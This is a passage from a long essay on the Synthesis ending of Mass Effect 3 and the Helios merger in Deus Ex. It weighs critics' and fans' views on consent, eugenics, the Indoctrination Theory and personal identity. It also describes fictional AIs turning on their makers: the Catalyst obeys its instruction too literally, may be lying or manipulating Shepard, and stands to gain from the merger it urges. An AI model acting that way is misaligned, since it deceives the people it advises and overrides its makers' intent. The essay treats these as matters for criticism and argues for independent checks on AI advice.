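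The claim that synthetics will surpass their makers is also plausible. The Catalyst says they must do so "by definition", because organics build them to overcome limits, which means letting them evolve. But synthetics that can destroy their makers may not want to. The Catalyst relies on its long experience of history to argue that they will wipe organics out, and this experience is weaker evidence than it sounds.

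The extinctions the Catalyst studied before the harvests all happened to species under the Leviathans' control, and enslaved species may not be a good guide to how free ones would treat their machines. Since then, the Reapers have ended every civilisation before anyone could find out how its relations with synthetics would turn out. The Catalyst therefore has long experience of harvesting civilisations but no evidence of how many would have survived if left alone.

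The Catalyst is itself a machine that destroyed its makers. Christian Hansen, a reader commenting on Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices* (2013), found it absurd that the Leviathans tried to stop AI rebellions by building an AI, which then rebelled. Yet the Leviathan whom Shepard meets denies that building it was a mistake, and says it "still serves its purpose". The Catalyst may have obeyed a reckless instruction too literally, and the Leviathans didn't foresee that they would be the first to suffer. Such literal obedience is a real danger, but the obvious precaution is to instruct powerful machines much more carefully.

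### The quarians and the geth

The main evidence against the Catalyst is a war between the quarians and the geth that the player can stop. The quarians built the geth and kept improving them. According to a fan essay at Giant Bomb, when the geth began to show signs of intelligence, the quarians feared for their lives and attacked. The geth won and drove the quarians off their home planet, Rannoch. The geth then kept largely to themselves for centuries, until some began worshipping the Reapers and fought for them in the first game.

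In *Mass Effect 3*, the quarians invade Rannoch to take it back, and the geth fall under Reaper control. Shepard breaks this control, which leaves the geth almost defenceless. A friendly geth called Legion then offers to upgrade its people with Reaper code. The upgrade would give them free will but also make them strong enough to destroy the quarian fleet. Shepard can let either side exterminate the other or, in some playthroughs, persuade both to stop. If they stop, both fleets join the war against the Reapers.

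Young (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, argues that the geth would have lived in peace if the Reapers had left them alone, and calls the Reapers "the only apparent cause" of the problem they claim to be solving. This slightly overstates the case, because the quarians attacked the geth long before the Reapers got involved. But the quarians created the geth, so that war reverses the Catalyst's rule that "The created will always rebel against their creators." Dan Pennell, another reader at Overthinking It, adds that the geth twice had the chance to wipe out the quarians.

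Some players think this makes the geth sound too innocent. Fans on TV Tropes point out that the geth killed anyone who came near their territory while claiming to want peace, and that Legion uses propaganda to win Shepard over. The war can also end as the Catalyst would predict. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending*, a critic recalls supporting the geth without realising that they would kill every quarian in existence and that Tali, a quarian friend of Shepard's, would throw herself off a cliff.

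The possible outcomes suggest that war between organics and synthetics depends a good deal on what people do, which casts doubt on the Catalyst's "always". One commenter at Overthinking It replies that fighting might still break out again in a few thousand years, and that the Reapers have far more data. That could be true, since the peace is very new when Shepard meets the Catalyst. But the Catalyst gives no date for its prediction, so no length of peace could prove it wrong.

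Mistwraithe, a reader of Young's essay, defends a better version of the claim that doesn't require every synthetic to turn on its makers. Mistwraithe argues that some short-sighted group will eventually build an AI that is violent by design and give it the means to make more machines. The friendliness of the geth doesn't refute this, because one hostile AI could be enough. Mistwraithe also admits that the games hardly support the idea, since their main examples show AIs doing the opposite.

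Even if this version is right, it doesn't justify the harvest. Pennell asks why the Reapers couldn't simply destroy a murderous AI when one appeared. They are the most powerful fleet in the galaxy and could have spent all that time policing it, much as Shepard has them do in the Control ending.

Synthesis may also not deal with even a single hostile machine. People will still have factories and computers after the merger, and someone could presumably use them to build a new mind that was never merged. The Catalyst could reply that people build synthetics to improve themselves and that perfected people won't need to. But curiosity, greed and military advantage are also reasons to build an AI, and *Mass Effect 3* doesn't show Synthesis removing them.

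EDI is a different sort of counterexample. Cerberus made her partly out of Reaper technology and restricted what she could do. Once free of these limits, she falls in love with Joker, the ship's pilot, and repeatedly risks her life for the crew. The Catalyst is right about her in the sense that she turns against her creators, since Cerberus is one of Shepard's enemies. But Cerberus deserved it, and rebelling against Cerberus is very different from wanting to kill all organics.

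The anonymously compiled *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020) highlights a conversation in which EDI proves able to rewrite her own core code on self-preservation, and claims that the Catalyst and the Reapers can't do the same. If so, the Catalyst, which has followed one instruction since before the first harvest, may be generalising from its own case when it assumes that synthetics can't change. An AI that can rewrite its values could change them for the worse, but it isn't bound to become an enemy.

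Windows Central complains that in the original game Shepard accepts the Catalyst's claims without protest. The Extended Cut lets Shepard argue a little, for example by pointing at the battle outside and asking how this is not conflict. The Catalyst replies that a fire isn't at war with what it burns. But even in this version, Shepard doesn't mention the geth or EDI, so the Catalyst never has to explain them.

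### Difference as the cause of war

The Catalyst comes closest to blaming the conflict between organics and synthetics on their differences when it says, "Organics seek perfection through technology. Synthetics seek perfection through understanding." Each side lacks something the other has, which Synthesis provides.

A sympathetic player could find some truth in this. A machine that understood what its makers cared about might not have tried to preserve them by turning them into a starship. The quarians attacked the geth because they didn't know what the geth would do next. On this interpretation, the conflict arises because the two sides can't understand each other, which is more believable than the idea that organic and synthetic life are natural enemies.

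EDI comes to understand her crew by living with them, and the quarians and the geth can make peace without becoming more alike. The organic species also have a long record of fighting one another, and they would still have plenty of reasons to fight if all the synthetics vanished. Young lists the genophage, the krogan rebellions and the wars with the insect-like rachni, and thinks each did more to shape the galaxy than the geth did.

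Input's critic objects that *Mass Effect 3* teaches players that different races will always try to subjugate one another and that "racially inclusive ideals are dangerous lies". This seems unfair to the game as a whole. Jerome Winter's 2023 book on the series, as Nardi summarises it in *Review of Bioware's Mass Effect*, presents the trilogy as underlining the importance of diplomacy, righting historical wrongs and overcoming bigotry. The objection is a good criticism of the Catalyst, though, because most people would be appalled by a proposal to end ethnic conflict by abolishing ethnic groups, even if it worked.

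It also isn't obvious why Synthesis would end the conflict. The Extended Cut shows peace after Synthesis, but it also shows peace after Destroy, which the Catalyst said wouldn't last. Neither epilogue covers enough time to show whether the peace holds.

One picture in the Synthesis epilogue suggests that the change goes further than the Catalyst admits. In some playthroughs, a brutal krogan called Wreav leads his species. After Destroy or Control, he raises an army even if the genophage is cured, apparently to take revenge on the species responsible for it. After Synthesis, he seems to give up the plan, and the krogan rebuild their cities instead. His quarrel was with other organics, so removing the line between organics and synthetics shouldn't have affected it. Either Synthesis gave him a new understanding of his enemies, or it changed what he wanted. Changing what people want would help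 to end wars, but it would also be a much more alarming thing to do to them.

The Catalyst's claim that Synthesis is now "inevitable" is also weak. Reapers say the same of the harvest, which the Catalyst has just agreed to abandon. And if the galaxy will reach Synthesis anyway, Shepard has less reason to bring it about now. People could destroy the Reapers first and then merge with machines at their own pace, which would also avoid changing them without their consent. The Catalyst could answer that a new war might kill everyone before then, but in that case Synthesis isn't inevitable.

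### Whether Synthesis completes the story

The Rock Paper Shotgun critic chose Synthesis and felt that all three games had led up to it. He had seen the geth become capable of independent choice and a human fall in love with an AI. He saw Synthesis as "a massive uniting step forward" out of a pattern that had repeated for aeons. Shepard has been part machine since the second game, which lends this reading some support. The Catalyst cites this when Shepard hesitates: "Synthetics are already part of you. Can you imagine your life without them?" Den of Geek goes further and finds several points in the story that reinforce the idea that the Reapers are right and cyborgs are superior.

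The geth, EDI and Joker pose a difficulty for defenders of Synthesis because they show beings cooperating while remaining different. Joker doesn't need to become partly synthetic to love EDI. If the trilogy is about learning to live with others, Synthesis could be its natural conclusion or a way to avoid the difficulty of learning to do so. Defenders can reply that everyone in the epilogue keeps their own personality, so the change is more like giving the whole galaxy a common language. That reply is fair if Synthesis only improves understanding, but it is harder to maintain if Synthesis also made Wreav give up his revenge.

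The same critic also defends the ending by arguing that the options are supposed to be bad. He admits that the game failed to establish properly that the central problem was synthetics destroying organics. But he thinks the Reapers have lost their way and no longer recognise the harm they do as evil. In his view, they are mistaken but immensely powerful, and the three choices are what such a power would offer.

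This reading works well for the ending in general, since it explains why every option is unpleasant and why a machine with such a poor argument gets to set the terms. It works less well for Synthesis, because the Catalyst prefers that option. If the Catalyst has misunderstood why wars happen, most of the case for Synthesis is lost. A player can still choose it for other reasons, as this critic apparently did, but the Extended Cut complicates matters by showing that the Catalyst's promises came true.

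Film Crit Hulk, a pseudonymous critic, defended the original ending as a work of art. According to Kotaku Australia, he thought the *Mass Effect* series was the long-awaited *Citizen Kane* of video games. In *Crisis on Question Mountain*, the novelist Max Gladstone sympathetically explains Hulk's view that the ending is about history's cycles, and that the three final scenes resemble one another because nobody at a turning point can see how different the futures will be. Gladstone thinks both Hulk and the protesters are right, and jokes that this position is his own Synthesis ending.

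Hulk also praised the talk with the Catalyst as long and in-depth. Nightmare Mode's *Hulk doesn't just smash…Now he trolls too!* (2012) replies that it is "by no reasonable standard" long or in-depth, which is hard to dispute for the original version. The lack of detail affects Synthesis more than the other options. Players already understand destroying or controlling an enemy, but they have no idea what it would be like to have a new kind of DNA, so they need more explanation to weigh Synthesis against the alternatives.

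Yussef Cole argues in Unwinnable's *The Mass Effect Issue* that the ending asks players to give up their heroic power fantasies and "make way for a new society". He compares players who wanted Shepard's universe to continue unchanged with wealthy technologists who see a major change in society only as a threat. Katherine Cross takes almost the opposite view in Uncanny Magazine. She thinks it would be cool to become a cyborg, but she calls the ending "the most toxic power fantasy writ large" because one person decides the fate of entire species. Cole is right that Shepard gives up a great deal. But before dying, Shepard makes the largest decision anyone in the galaxy has ever made, and redesigning everyone else is hard to see as a way of giving up power.

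Cross also thinks the ending reflects a misunderstanding of what players enjoyed about the series. She argues that *Mass Effect* is about achieving ideal outcomes, such as stopping a war that looked unstoppable. Synthesis differs in how the player achieves peace, though it might seem ideal because everyone except Shepard lives. Shepard brings it about by jumping into a beam of light, while peace on Rannoch takes persuasion and some trust between the two sides.

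Young objects partly to the timing. He compares the scene to Frodo reaching Mount Doom and learning from a stranger that the Ring doesn't matter and that the real issue is what to do about wizards. He says players wouldn't care how well the Catalyst explained itself, because they had spent three games trying to stop the Reapers. This may be too harsh, since much of the trilogy concerns the geth and EDI. But those stories had prepared players to doubt the Catalyst, and the ending requires them to act on its advice or lose the war.

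### Space magic and the endings BioWare dropped

Chris Hepler wrote EDI's dialogue for *Mass Effect 3* and looked after the consistency of its fictional world. "The ending relies on space magic," he told TheGamer. He says the lead writer, the lead gameplay designer and the executive producer accepted this from the start because they wanted one decision that would affect the whole galaxy.

Hepler doesn't think any of the options is the right answer for everyone. Destroy may leave the problem of AI unsolved, and Control rewards the Reapers. Synthesis sounds like permanent peace but violates the bodily autonomy of everyone in the galaxy. He considers this part of the ending a success, though he found much of the fans' criticism legitimate and felt better about the team's work after the Extended Cut came out. He says the team never planned the Indoctrination Theory, fans' reading of the final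 scene as the Reapers' attempt to control Shepard's mind.

The Rock Paper Shotgun critic had already accepted relays that throw a spaceship across the galaxy, so he could accept the magic of a green light that turns everyone into "robothumans". But players learn what the relays do at the beginning and see them do it for three games, whereas nobody has seen Synthesis before Shepard has to decide whether to choose it. The Catalyst doesn't really explain how it works, so a player can't tell whether it would prevent wars by helping people understand each other, by changing their desires or in some other way. Players need to know this to judge the argument, so the objection to the magic is about more than bad science.

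Hepler wanted the Crucible to work without magic, by using the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. He took the idea from Nancy Kress's novel *Probability Moon*. The pulse would have destroyed heavy elements but spared the light ones that make up living bodies. He and another writer, Ann Lemay, settled on niobium, a metal used in surgical implants, as the likely cut-off. The Reapers would have died, along with Shepard, whose body contains a lot of cybernetics. People aboard spaceships might have died too, but civilians at a safe distance would have been fine.

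He never pitched it. The leads had approved Destroy, Control and Synthesis before he finished the second of three planned in-game articles about the weapon, and he worried that Kress might sue. His ending would have won the war without requiring anyone to accept a theory about organics and synthetics, and would have left the galaxy's inhabitants to work out their relations with AI, though TheGamer wonders what would have happened to EDI.

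Earlier plans gave the Reapers a different motive. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3*, a news story about the abandoned ideas, quotes Drew Karpyshyn, the former lead writer, who left BioWare shortly before the team finished the second game. His team had considered a plot about dark energy, a force that only organics could use. In one version, using it hastened the end of the universe, so the Reapers kept wiping out the species that learned how. In another, the universe was going to collapse, and only biotics, the psychic powers some organics have, could prevent it. The Reapers couldn't use biotics, so they kept starting civilisation over in search of a species that could use them well enough, and the asari and the Protheans had come close.

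Karpyshyn stresses that none of this was "super fleshed out" and that fans fill in the gaps with whatever they would have liked. In a 2022 interview, he described another plan the team had taken seriously, in which the heroes lured the Reapers into the relay network and blew it up.

None of these plots depends on organics and synthetics being natural enemies. The collapsing-universe plot might even have provided a better reason to merge, though Karpyshyn doesn't mention a merger. If the Reapers needed an ability that only organics had, and organics needed the Reapers' knowledge to survive, both sides would have gained from merging.

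The idea of Synthesis doesn't seem to depend on the Catalyst's argument either. PC Gamer's *One early idea for Mass Effect 3's ending involved a reaper god* describes a draft in which Shepard met a Reaper Queen instead of the child, and she offered to combine "the best parts of you and the best parts of me" and send the result out into the universe. The article calls this draft about as nonsensical as the finished version, but credits it with avoiding the "weaksauce argument" that organics and synthetics can never get along.

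## Consent: changing everyone on an AI's advice

Many players who turn down Synthesis think it might well work, but object that Shepard has no right to choose it for everybody else. ShadyPingu, in *The disturbing implications of Synethesis (Spoilers)*, a thread on Giant Bomb's forum, thought the offer sounded like a good deal until they took a break and thought about it. They were bothered by altering every organism in the galaxy "at their most basic level, without their consent". The blog The Alexandrian similarly describes the choice as forcing everyone to become something they aren't.

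In an optional line in *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard can raise this objection with the Catalyst: "I can't make that decision. I won't." The Catalyst replies that Shepard is already partly synthetic. That might reassure someone who was afraid of implants, but it doesn't address Shepard's worry about having no authority over other people's bodies.

The objection has three premises:

1. Synthesis makes a deep change to the body, and perhaps the mind, of every living thing in the galaxy.
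2. Nobody except Shepard has agreed to it.
3. It is wrong to change people deeply without their agreement, even for their own good.

The first two are hard to dispute. Defenders of Synthesis usually reply that the third has exceptions, including the last hour of a war of extermination.

### Whether the emergency excuses it

Karkarov, who defends Synthesis in the same Giant Bomb thread, calls it the only good ending because only one person dies and everyone keeps their free will. Destroy kills EDI and the geth, and Control takes away the Reapers' ability to choose, also without asking them. If a lack of consent rules out Synthesis, it seems to rule out the other two as well.

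This shows that a player can't avoid imposing something on somebody, but some impositions are worse than others, and the ranking depends on whom you ask. A geth would surely prefer a new body to death. A farmer with no implants, on a planet the Reapers haven't reached, loses very little under Destroy and might strongly prefer it. A player who picks Destroy out of respect for the farmer's consent kills geth who didn't consent to that. So the objection counts against Synthesis without showing that Destroy is better. A player writing for Game Developer chose Synthesis by roughly this reasoning. He didn't know what it would do to people, but he couldn't bear to kill the geth just after they had gained individuality, and he didn't think his Shepard would control anyone's mind.

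Another reply is that doing nothing kills billions. If Shepard refuses every option, he or she gives a stirring speech about fighting for "the right to choose our own fate" and dying free, and then the Reapers win. Refusing is also a decision on everyone's behalf, because everyone else dies for Shepard's principle without being asked whether they share it.

That is a good argument against refusing, but it gives little support to Synthesis in particular. An emergency justifies only what the rescue requires. A surgeon may stop an unconscious woman's bleeding without her consent, but he may not also straighten her nose. Destroy and Control would both end the harvest without rebuilding anyone's cells, so the emergency supports Synthesis only for a player who has already ruled them out. Synthesis would also transform the younger species that the Reapers spare, although they face no harvest for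 another 50,000 years.

Defenders can also argue that in a crisis somebody has to decide for everyone, and that we normally accept this. John Perich, writing about the original ending for Overthinking It, compares Shepard with the chief executive in Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion*, who learns that the teleportation network joining humanity's worlds is a trap laid by AIs and has it destroyed, killing millions to save trillions. Perich thinks ordinary morality is of little help to a person in that position, and asks who could advise her.

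But Simmons's chief executive governs the people she is deciding for, whereas Shepard is a soldier. The galaxy's governments handed over their fleets and scientists to beat the Reapers, and it is a stretch to treat this as permission to redesign their citizens. They also accepted the risks of an untested weapon when they built the Crucible without knowing what it would do. A defender might argue that this covers any outcome, but it is unlikely that any of them had considered that the weapon might give everyone new DNA.

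It is also unclear how far Shepard represents anyone. In *When (and What) Queerness Counts* (2018), an article mainly about the series' gay and lesbian characters, Youngblood argues that *Mass Effect 3* turns the universe into an "agency-less resource pool". Each species or fleet that joins Shepard adds points to a military score. A map shows each region's readiness as a percentage, which only the player's own fighting can raise. The final score determines which options the Catalyst offers, and Synthesis requires a high one. The player therefore has to win the support of many peoples before being able to change them all without their consent.

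Oddly, the Catalyst seems to believe in some form of consent. It says its earlier attempts at something like Synthesis failed because this "is not something that can be...forced", and then tells Shepard, "You are ready. And you may choose it." It isn't clear whether "you" means Shepard or organic life in general. If it means Shepard, the change is still forced on everyone else. If it means all organics, the Catalyst is judging whether the whole galaxy is willing based only on Shepard, who is badly injured.

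### Would a harmless change still be wrong?

The trilogy includes another case of outsiders altering a species for the sake of peace. The genophage cut the krogan's live births to about one in a thousand. Mordin, a scientist who worked on it, defends it in *Mass Effect 2* as "not punishment" and compares the work to gardening. In the third game he wants to cure it, and if Shepard tries to stop him he shouts, "I made a mistake!" Players appalled by the genophage have some reason to be suspicious of Synthesis. But the genophage did terrible harm, while Synthesis appears to make people healthier, so it matters whether the genophage was wrong only because of the harm it did.

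Synthesis would probably wrong people even if it hurt nobody and anyone could undo it the next morning. Most people would feel wronged if a neighbour let herself into their house while they were away, sat in a chair for an hour and left everything as she found it. This counts against the view that people have a complaint only if they have lost something, and a body is at least as much one's own as a house. The wrong done by this harmless version of Synthesis would be slight, however, and stopping a war would easily outweigh it.

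The real Synthesis is much harder to excuse. Katherine Cross supposes in Uncanny Magazine that billions of others would have "profound personal, moral, and spiritual objections". For someone whose religion requires her to leave her body as it was made, the change is a harm even if she never falls ill again, and no medical test would detect that harm. Nobody in the game mentions a way to reverse the change. Having one would matter a good deal, because it would let people refuse afterward even though they had no chance to beforehand.

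People sometimes come to approve of things that others did to them without asking, as many adults are glad their parents made them learn to swim. But their approval is good evidence only if they are judging freely. Everyone seems happy in the epilogue, but if Synthesis also changes what people want, as Wreav's change of heart suggests it might, it may have produced their approval as well.

### Assimilation and eugenics

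Some critics also complain that Synthesis destroys the differences between peoples, which they could object to even if everybody had agreed to the change. ShadyPingu takes the ending to mean that lasting peace requires "homogeneity on a galactic scale", and finds this terrifying in a series about very different species learning to work together. Javik, the last survivor of the ancient Protheans, says that his people lost to the Reapers because they were too alike to adapt.

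Input's *'Mass Effect 3' works better as propaganda than an RPG* makes the harshest version of the charge, calling Synthesis "eugenic assimilation". The critic argues that the ending treats race as a genetic fact and genetic diversity as a cause of war, then eliminates that diversity by creating a master race with glowing green eyes. He doubts that BioWare meant any of this.

Eugenicists tried to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Like them, the Catalyst treats the biology of whole populations as a problem and proposes to correct it for the good of all. It speaks of organics being "perfected" and of "the final evolution of all life". People who know what twentieth-century governments did in the name of eugenics are right to be alarmed by that language.

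The comparison fails in other ways. Eugenicists sorted people into fit and unfit, and sterilised or killed the unfit. Synthesis ranks nobody and stops nobody from having children, and in the epilogue the krogan can have more of them. The genophage is a far better match for eugenics, and Cross does call it eugenicist. Assimilation is closer to Synthesis than eugenics is, but governments that assimilate minorities usually make them copy the majority. Under Synthesis, organics and synthetics both change, and neither is the model for the other. Input claims that the choice is morally the same as what the Reapers do, but the Reapers kill the people they combine.

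It isn't clear that Synthesis makes everybody alike. Karkarov argues that an asari is still an asari afterwards, with the same personality and culture, and that Liara is the same person with glowing green eyes. He had watched all three original endings and seen the same people walk out of the ship with the same expressions. ShadyPingu replies that this may only show how little time or money BioWare had left. But the pictures in the later Extended Cut also show the species as recognisably separate, which favours Karkarov.

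The criticism that still holds is narrower than Input's. Synthesis leaves many ways of life in place but makes it impossible to be wholly organic or wholly synthetic, which some people presumably valued. It also does this to solve a problem that the quarians and the geth can solve, as the player at Game Developer puts it, "without artificially becoming one people". Input's critic recommends playing the third game without importing choices from the first two, which makes peace between the quarians and the geth impossible and the ending look bleaker and more consistent. He admits that most players of the 2021 remaster did import their choices.

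### The Indoctrination Theory

Many fans questioned even Shepard's own consent. In the series, people who spend time around Reapers or their devices can slowly fall under the Reapers' control, a process called indoctrination. According to the Indoctrination Theory, this is happening to Shepard in the last scenes of *Mass Effect 3*.

Game Rant's *'Mass Effect 3' Endings Explained?* summarised the theory a few weeks after the game came out, when the main thread about it on BioWare's forum had already passed 815 pages. In some versions, Shepard never reaches the Citadel, the conversation with the Catalyst takes place in Shepard's head, and the three choices are a test of whether Shepard resists the Reapers. Shepard resists only by choosing Destroy. Choosing Control means giving in to the Reapers, and choosing Synthesis lets Reaper code infect every organic in the galaxy, much as it had infected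 the geth.

Fans cited several kinds of evidence:

- Shepard has been near Reapers and their artefacts in all three games.
- Nobody but Shepard ever speaks to the boy whose form the Catalyst takes, or even seems to notice him.
- Shepard has hallucinations, severe self-doubt and trouble moving, which are symptoms of indoctrination.
- Dialogue options normally appear in blue for the merciful "paragon" choice and red for the ruthless "renegade" one. At the end, Control is blue and Destroy is red, as if somebody wanted to make Destroy look wrong.
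- Shepard wakes up only after Destroy.

The colours don't prove much, since Destroy does kill a friendly species and red is a natural colour for it. Quick, in *Queer Fate and Mass Effect* (2019), likes the theory but says it depends on one easily missed clue and a lot of supposition. The Catalyst's appearance as the boy is better evidence. Mass Effect Indoctrination (2012), a fan site devoted to the theory, argues that the Catalyst must have looked into Shepard's mind to find the boy, and probably chose him to gain sympathy. It compares this with the Leviathan expansion, where one of the Catalyst's makers enters Shepard's mind and appears as people Shepard remembers. It is therefore quite plausible that the Catalyst is influencing Shepard, but much less plausible that the whole scene is a dream.

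The Extended Cut is awkward for the theory too, because it shows the galaxy at peace long after Synthesis has killed Shepard. Believers can say that this is part of the illusion, but they could say the same about any scene, so nothing in the game could count against the theory.

BioWare at first avoided saying whether the theory was right. Asked about it at the PAX East convention that spring, Michael Gamble replied, according to Gameranx, that "it illustrates how committed the fanbase is". In 2021, Chris Hepler told TheGamer that the team had never planned it, but he said they had made the ending "a little trippy" because Shepard is close to death, and that the child's words might have some subconscious power. He also encouraged fans to keep writing stories about the theory.

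Hepler's answer settles only what the writers planned. A player who doesn't think that anybody is dreaming can still worry about whether Shepard should trust the Catalyst. In the Giant Bomb thread, nutter calls the decision "an ugly choice presented by an unreliable host". The Catalyst even gives Shepard a reason for suspicion. It says that the Illusive Man, the leader of Cerberus, could never have controlled the Reapers as he wanted, "because we already controlled him", and then offers Shepard the chance to control them.

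### What happened to Saren

nutter also says that Synthesis was the goal of Saren, the villain of the first game. Saren was one of the Spectres, elite agents who answer directly to the galaxy's government, and Shepard later joins them. According to Mass Effect Wiki's *Saren Arterius*, he found a Reaper called Sovereign and meant to use it as a weapon. When he learned what the Reapers had done to earlier civilisations, he decided that fighting them was hopeless and that organics could survive only by proving themselves useful. By the end, his body full of Reaper implants, he describes himself as a union of organic and machine with "the strengths of both, the weaknesses of neither".

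The Catalyst's promise that organics and synthetics will each gain what they lack sounds very much like Saren's, but their plans differ. Saren wanted organics to serve the Reapers and merged only his own body with machines. Synthesis ends the harvest, and nobody is a servant in the epilogue. So it goes too far to say that choosing Synthesis finishes Saren's work.

Saren is more useful as a warning about judgement. He knew about indoctrination, feared it, and set up a laboratory to study it. His experiments showed that people became less capable as Sovereign's control over them grew. He reasoned that Sovereign needed him to be capable and would therefore leave his mind alone. His argument was sensible and based on real evidence, but it was wrong, and Sovereign took control of him so gradually that he remained certain he was right.

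If that can happen to Saren, Shepard can't rule it out by feeling clear-headed. Shepard at least warned Saren that Sovereign was manipulating him. The warning made Saren doubt, and although Sovereign responded with more implants, Shepard can still persuade him to kill himself before he lets the other Reapers in. Nobody else is there to give Shepard a similar warning when the Catalyst makes its offer.

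### An adviser with something to gain

JC Denton faces a similar difficulty with Helios. In both games the AI proposes the merger and stands to gain from it. Helios would get a partner and a world to govern. The Catalyst would die under Destroy and lose its place to Shepard under Control. Synthesis, which the Catalyst calls ideal, is the only choice that ends the war and leaves the Reapers alive without a master.

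An adviser with a stake in the decision can still be right. Surgeons earn money from operations, and many people need them. But a patient can get a second opinion, look up the surgeon's record and sue if things go wrong. Shepard has only the Catalyst's word. JC is slightly better off, because he can walk away from Helios to think, his other advisers want him to do something else, and Bob Page's plan to merge with Helios is some evidence that the procedure works. However, none of this is evidence of what Helios would do with the power.

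The Catalyst is plausibly sincere. It was winning the war and could have left Shepard to bleed to death. Instead it volunteers, "It is now in your power to destroy us," and admits that its makers "did not approve" of becoming the first Reaper, which a careful liar would surely have left out. It seems to want Synthesis and to need Shepard's help to get it. But an AI can sincerely want a merger and be wrong about what it would do to people, and this one may have misread even its original task. The Leviathans say they told it to preserve life, while the Catalyst says they told it to make peace between organics and synthetics. Mass Effect Indoctrination takes this mismatch as a sign that the Catalyst is lying or has abandoned its task.

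A Forbes article that the site quotes compares Shepard's position to finding an unknown blue potion in a dungeon. A player will happily drink it, because at worst they have to restart the level. Shepard can't restart, and so has good reason to refuse all three options. The site replies that Destroy is still better than refusing. If the Catalyst is lying, Shepard loses very little by trying Destroy, because EDI and the geth will die anyway if the Reapers win.

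The reply is persuasive for Destroy but not for Synthesis. If the Catalyst is wrong about Destroy, the weapon probably fails and people die as they would have anyway. If it is wrong about Synthesis, everyone in the galaxy might go on living with minds controlled by the Reapers, and they might not be able to tell. Players know this doesn't happen because they can reload and watch every ending, but Shepard has to decide without that knowledge.

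### What to ask for first

A person in Shepard's or JC's place could reasonably demand several things before agreeing:

- **A ceasefire.** The Catalyst says it controls the Reapers, and never explains why they can't stop shooting while Shepard thinks. If an arsonist offered a family a way out of the house he had set alight, we wouldn't treat their acceptance as free. Shepard does have some leverage, since the Crucible can destroy the Reapers, and could at least ask.
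- **A straight answer about minds.** The AI should say whether the merger changes what people want or only what they know and can do.
- **Evidence that doesn't come from the AI.** EDI might be able to examine records of the Catalyst's earlier attempts. Engineers who don't work for Page could inspect Helios.
- **A trial on volunteers.** One willing human and one willing geth would be a start. JC is a volunteer, but his trial would put him in charge of the world on the first day.
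- **Somebody outside.** A person who has not merged should be able to check on those who have, and have the power to stop the process.
- **A way to refuse or go back.** This would answer much of the original objection about consent.

An honest AI would have little reason to resent these requests, and a refusal to discuss any of them would be informative. But some would take longer than Shepard has, even with a ceasefire. A player who can't get answers may sensibly choose whatever would do the least damage if the AI is wrong, which for Shepard is probably Destroy. But if the Catalyst was telling the truth, the geth will have died because Shepard didn't believe it, without anyone asking them whether they would have taken the risk.

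## Who is left after a merger

JC Denton agrees to merge with Helios without learning what the merger will do to him. When he asks, Helios answers, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." As nulltheorem points out, Helios doesn't promise that JC will keep his memory or personality. nulltheorem still reads the answer hopefully: if a self consists of its choices, JC lives on in his choice to merge and becomes the conscience of something larger. But choosing to merge doesn't ensure that JC survives the merger, just as choosing to take a sleeping pill doesn't keep a person awake. If people are their choices, JC should find out who will make the choices after the merger before he agrees to it.

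That is a separate matter from whether he will exist at all, since he could survive the merger as a passenger.

### Tests of survival

Philosophers of personal identity often ask what it takes for somebody to exist at a later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes this from the everyday question of whether somebody will still be "the same person", meaning the same sort of person. A soldier's wife may call him a different man when he comes home changed, but she doesn't mean that her husband is dead. Wreav, the krogan leader who seems to give up his revenge under Synthesis, may have changed only in this everyday sense.

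On physical accounts of survival, you are whoever later has your body or is the same living organism. An awkward consequence is that if surgeons moved your brain into another person's head, you would be the body left behind with an empty skull, even though the patient who woke up would remember your life and answer to your name. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have preferred some form of psychological continuity, in which you are whoever later inherits your memories, beliefs and character through an unbroken chain of causes. Other philosophers think a person's survival depends on the brain itself.

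The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people care too much about identity. Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival* that Parfit held there may be no definite answer to whether a later person is you, and that we should instead value psychological links to later people. Delancey adds in his lecture notes, *PHL471*, that these links come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. On Parfit's view, then, what matters about survival comes in degrees.

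| Case | Same body or brain? | Psychological continuity? | How much of what matters to Parfit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JC after Helios | Yes, as far as the sequel shows | Yes, but Helios continues in the same being | Perhaps a good deal |
| Shepard in Synthesis | No | No sign of any | None |
| Everyone else in Synthesis | Yes, though altered | Apparently | Nearly all, unless their desires have changed |
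| The AI in Control | No | Only if copying counts | A good deal at first |

Shepard is the easy case, causing the merger in Mass Effect 3's Synthesis ending but not living to take part in it. Shepard's body breaks down in the beam, and no mind of Shepard's appears afterwards. Shepard doesn't live on in everybody either, though a fan might say so because Shepard's energy helps to create their new framework. A woman who dies after donating a kidney doesn't survive in the man who receives it, and he has more of her than anyone in the galaxy seems to have of Shepard.

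### Two minds in one being

JC does better on the physical test, because Alex finds him in a recognisable body in *Invisible War*. His wish to rescue his brother Paul suggests that something of the old JC remains. He has lost his respect for the democratic institutions he once defended to Helios, but this may be an ordinary change of mind over twenty years.

The psychological test leads to a contradiction. If inheriting JC's mind is enough to make the merged being JC, then inheriting Helios's mind is enough to make it Helios. But JC and Helios were two different beings, and the merged being can't be identical to both.

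Philosophers are more familiar with the reverse problem, in which one person becomes two. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different head, and both patients wake up with your memories. They can't both be you, because they are two people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common solution is that a past or future being is you only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with you. On this view, you would survive if only one half of your brain lived on, but not if both did.

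Under this rule, JC and Helios both cease to exist when they merge at Area 51, and somebody new begins. This is hard to believe, because JC would be dead even if all his memories and habits survived, simply because Helios was there too. Parfit takes cases like this as a reason to stop worrying about who is identical to whom. On his view, JC should ask how much of him will carry over.

The games' stories contain two discouraging precedents. After Daedalus fuses with Icarus to become Helios, it never acts separately again, though its goal of a utopia may have survived. In the wider *Mass Effect* story, according to the Mass Effect Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, an experimental AI called SAM-E is paired with a soldier, Cora Harper. In an emergency, its maker has to integrate SAM-E back into the larger AI it came from, which erases SAM-E's personality.

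JC would also be joining a much larger mind, since Helios has access to the whole world's communications and JC has only one man's memories. Even so, JC could shape nearly everything the pair does if he supplies what they care about and Helios supplies the facts.

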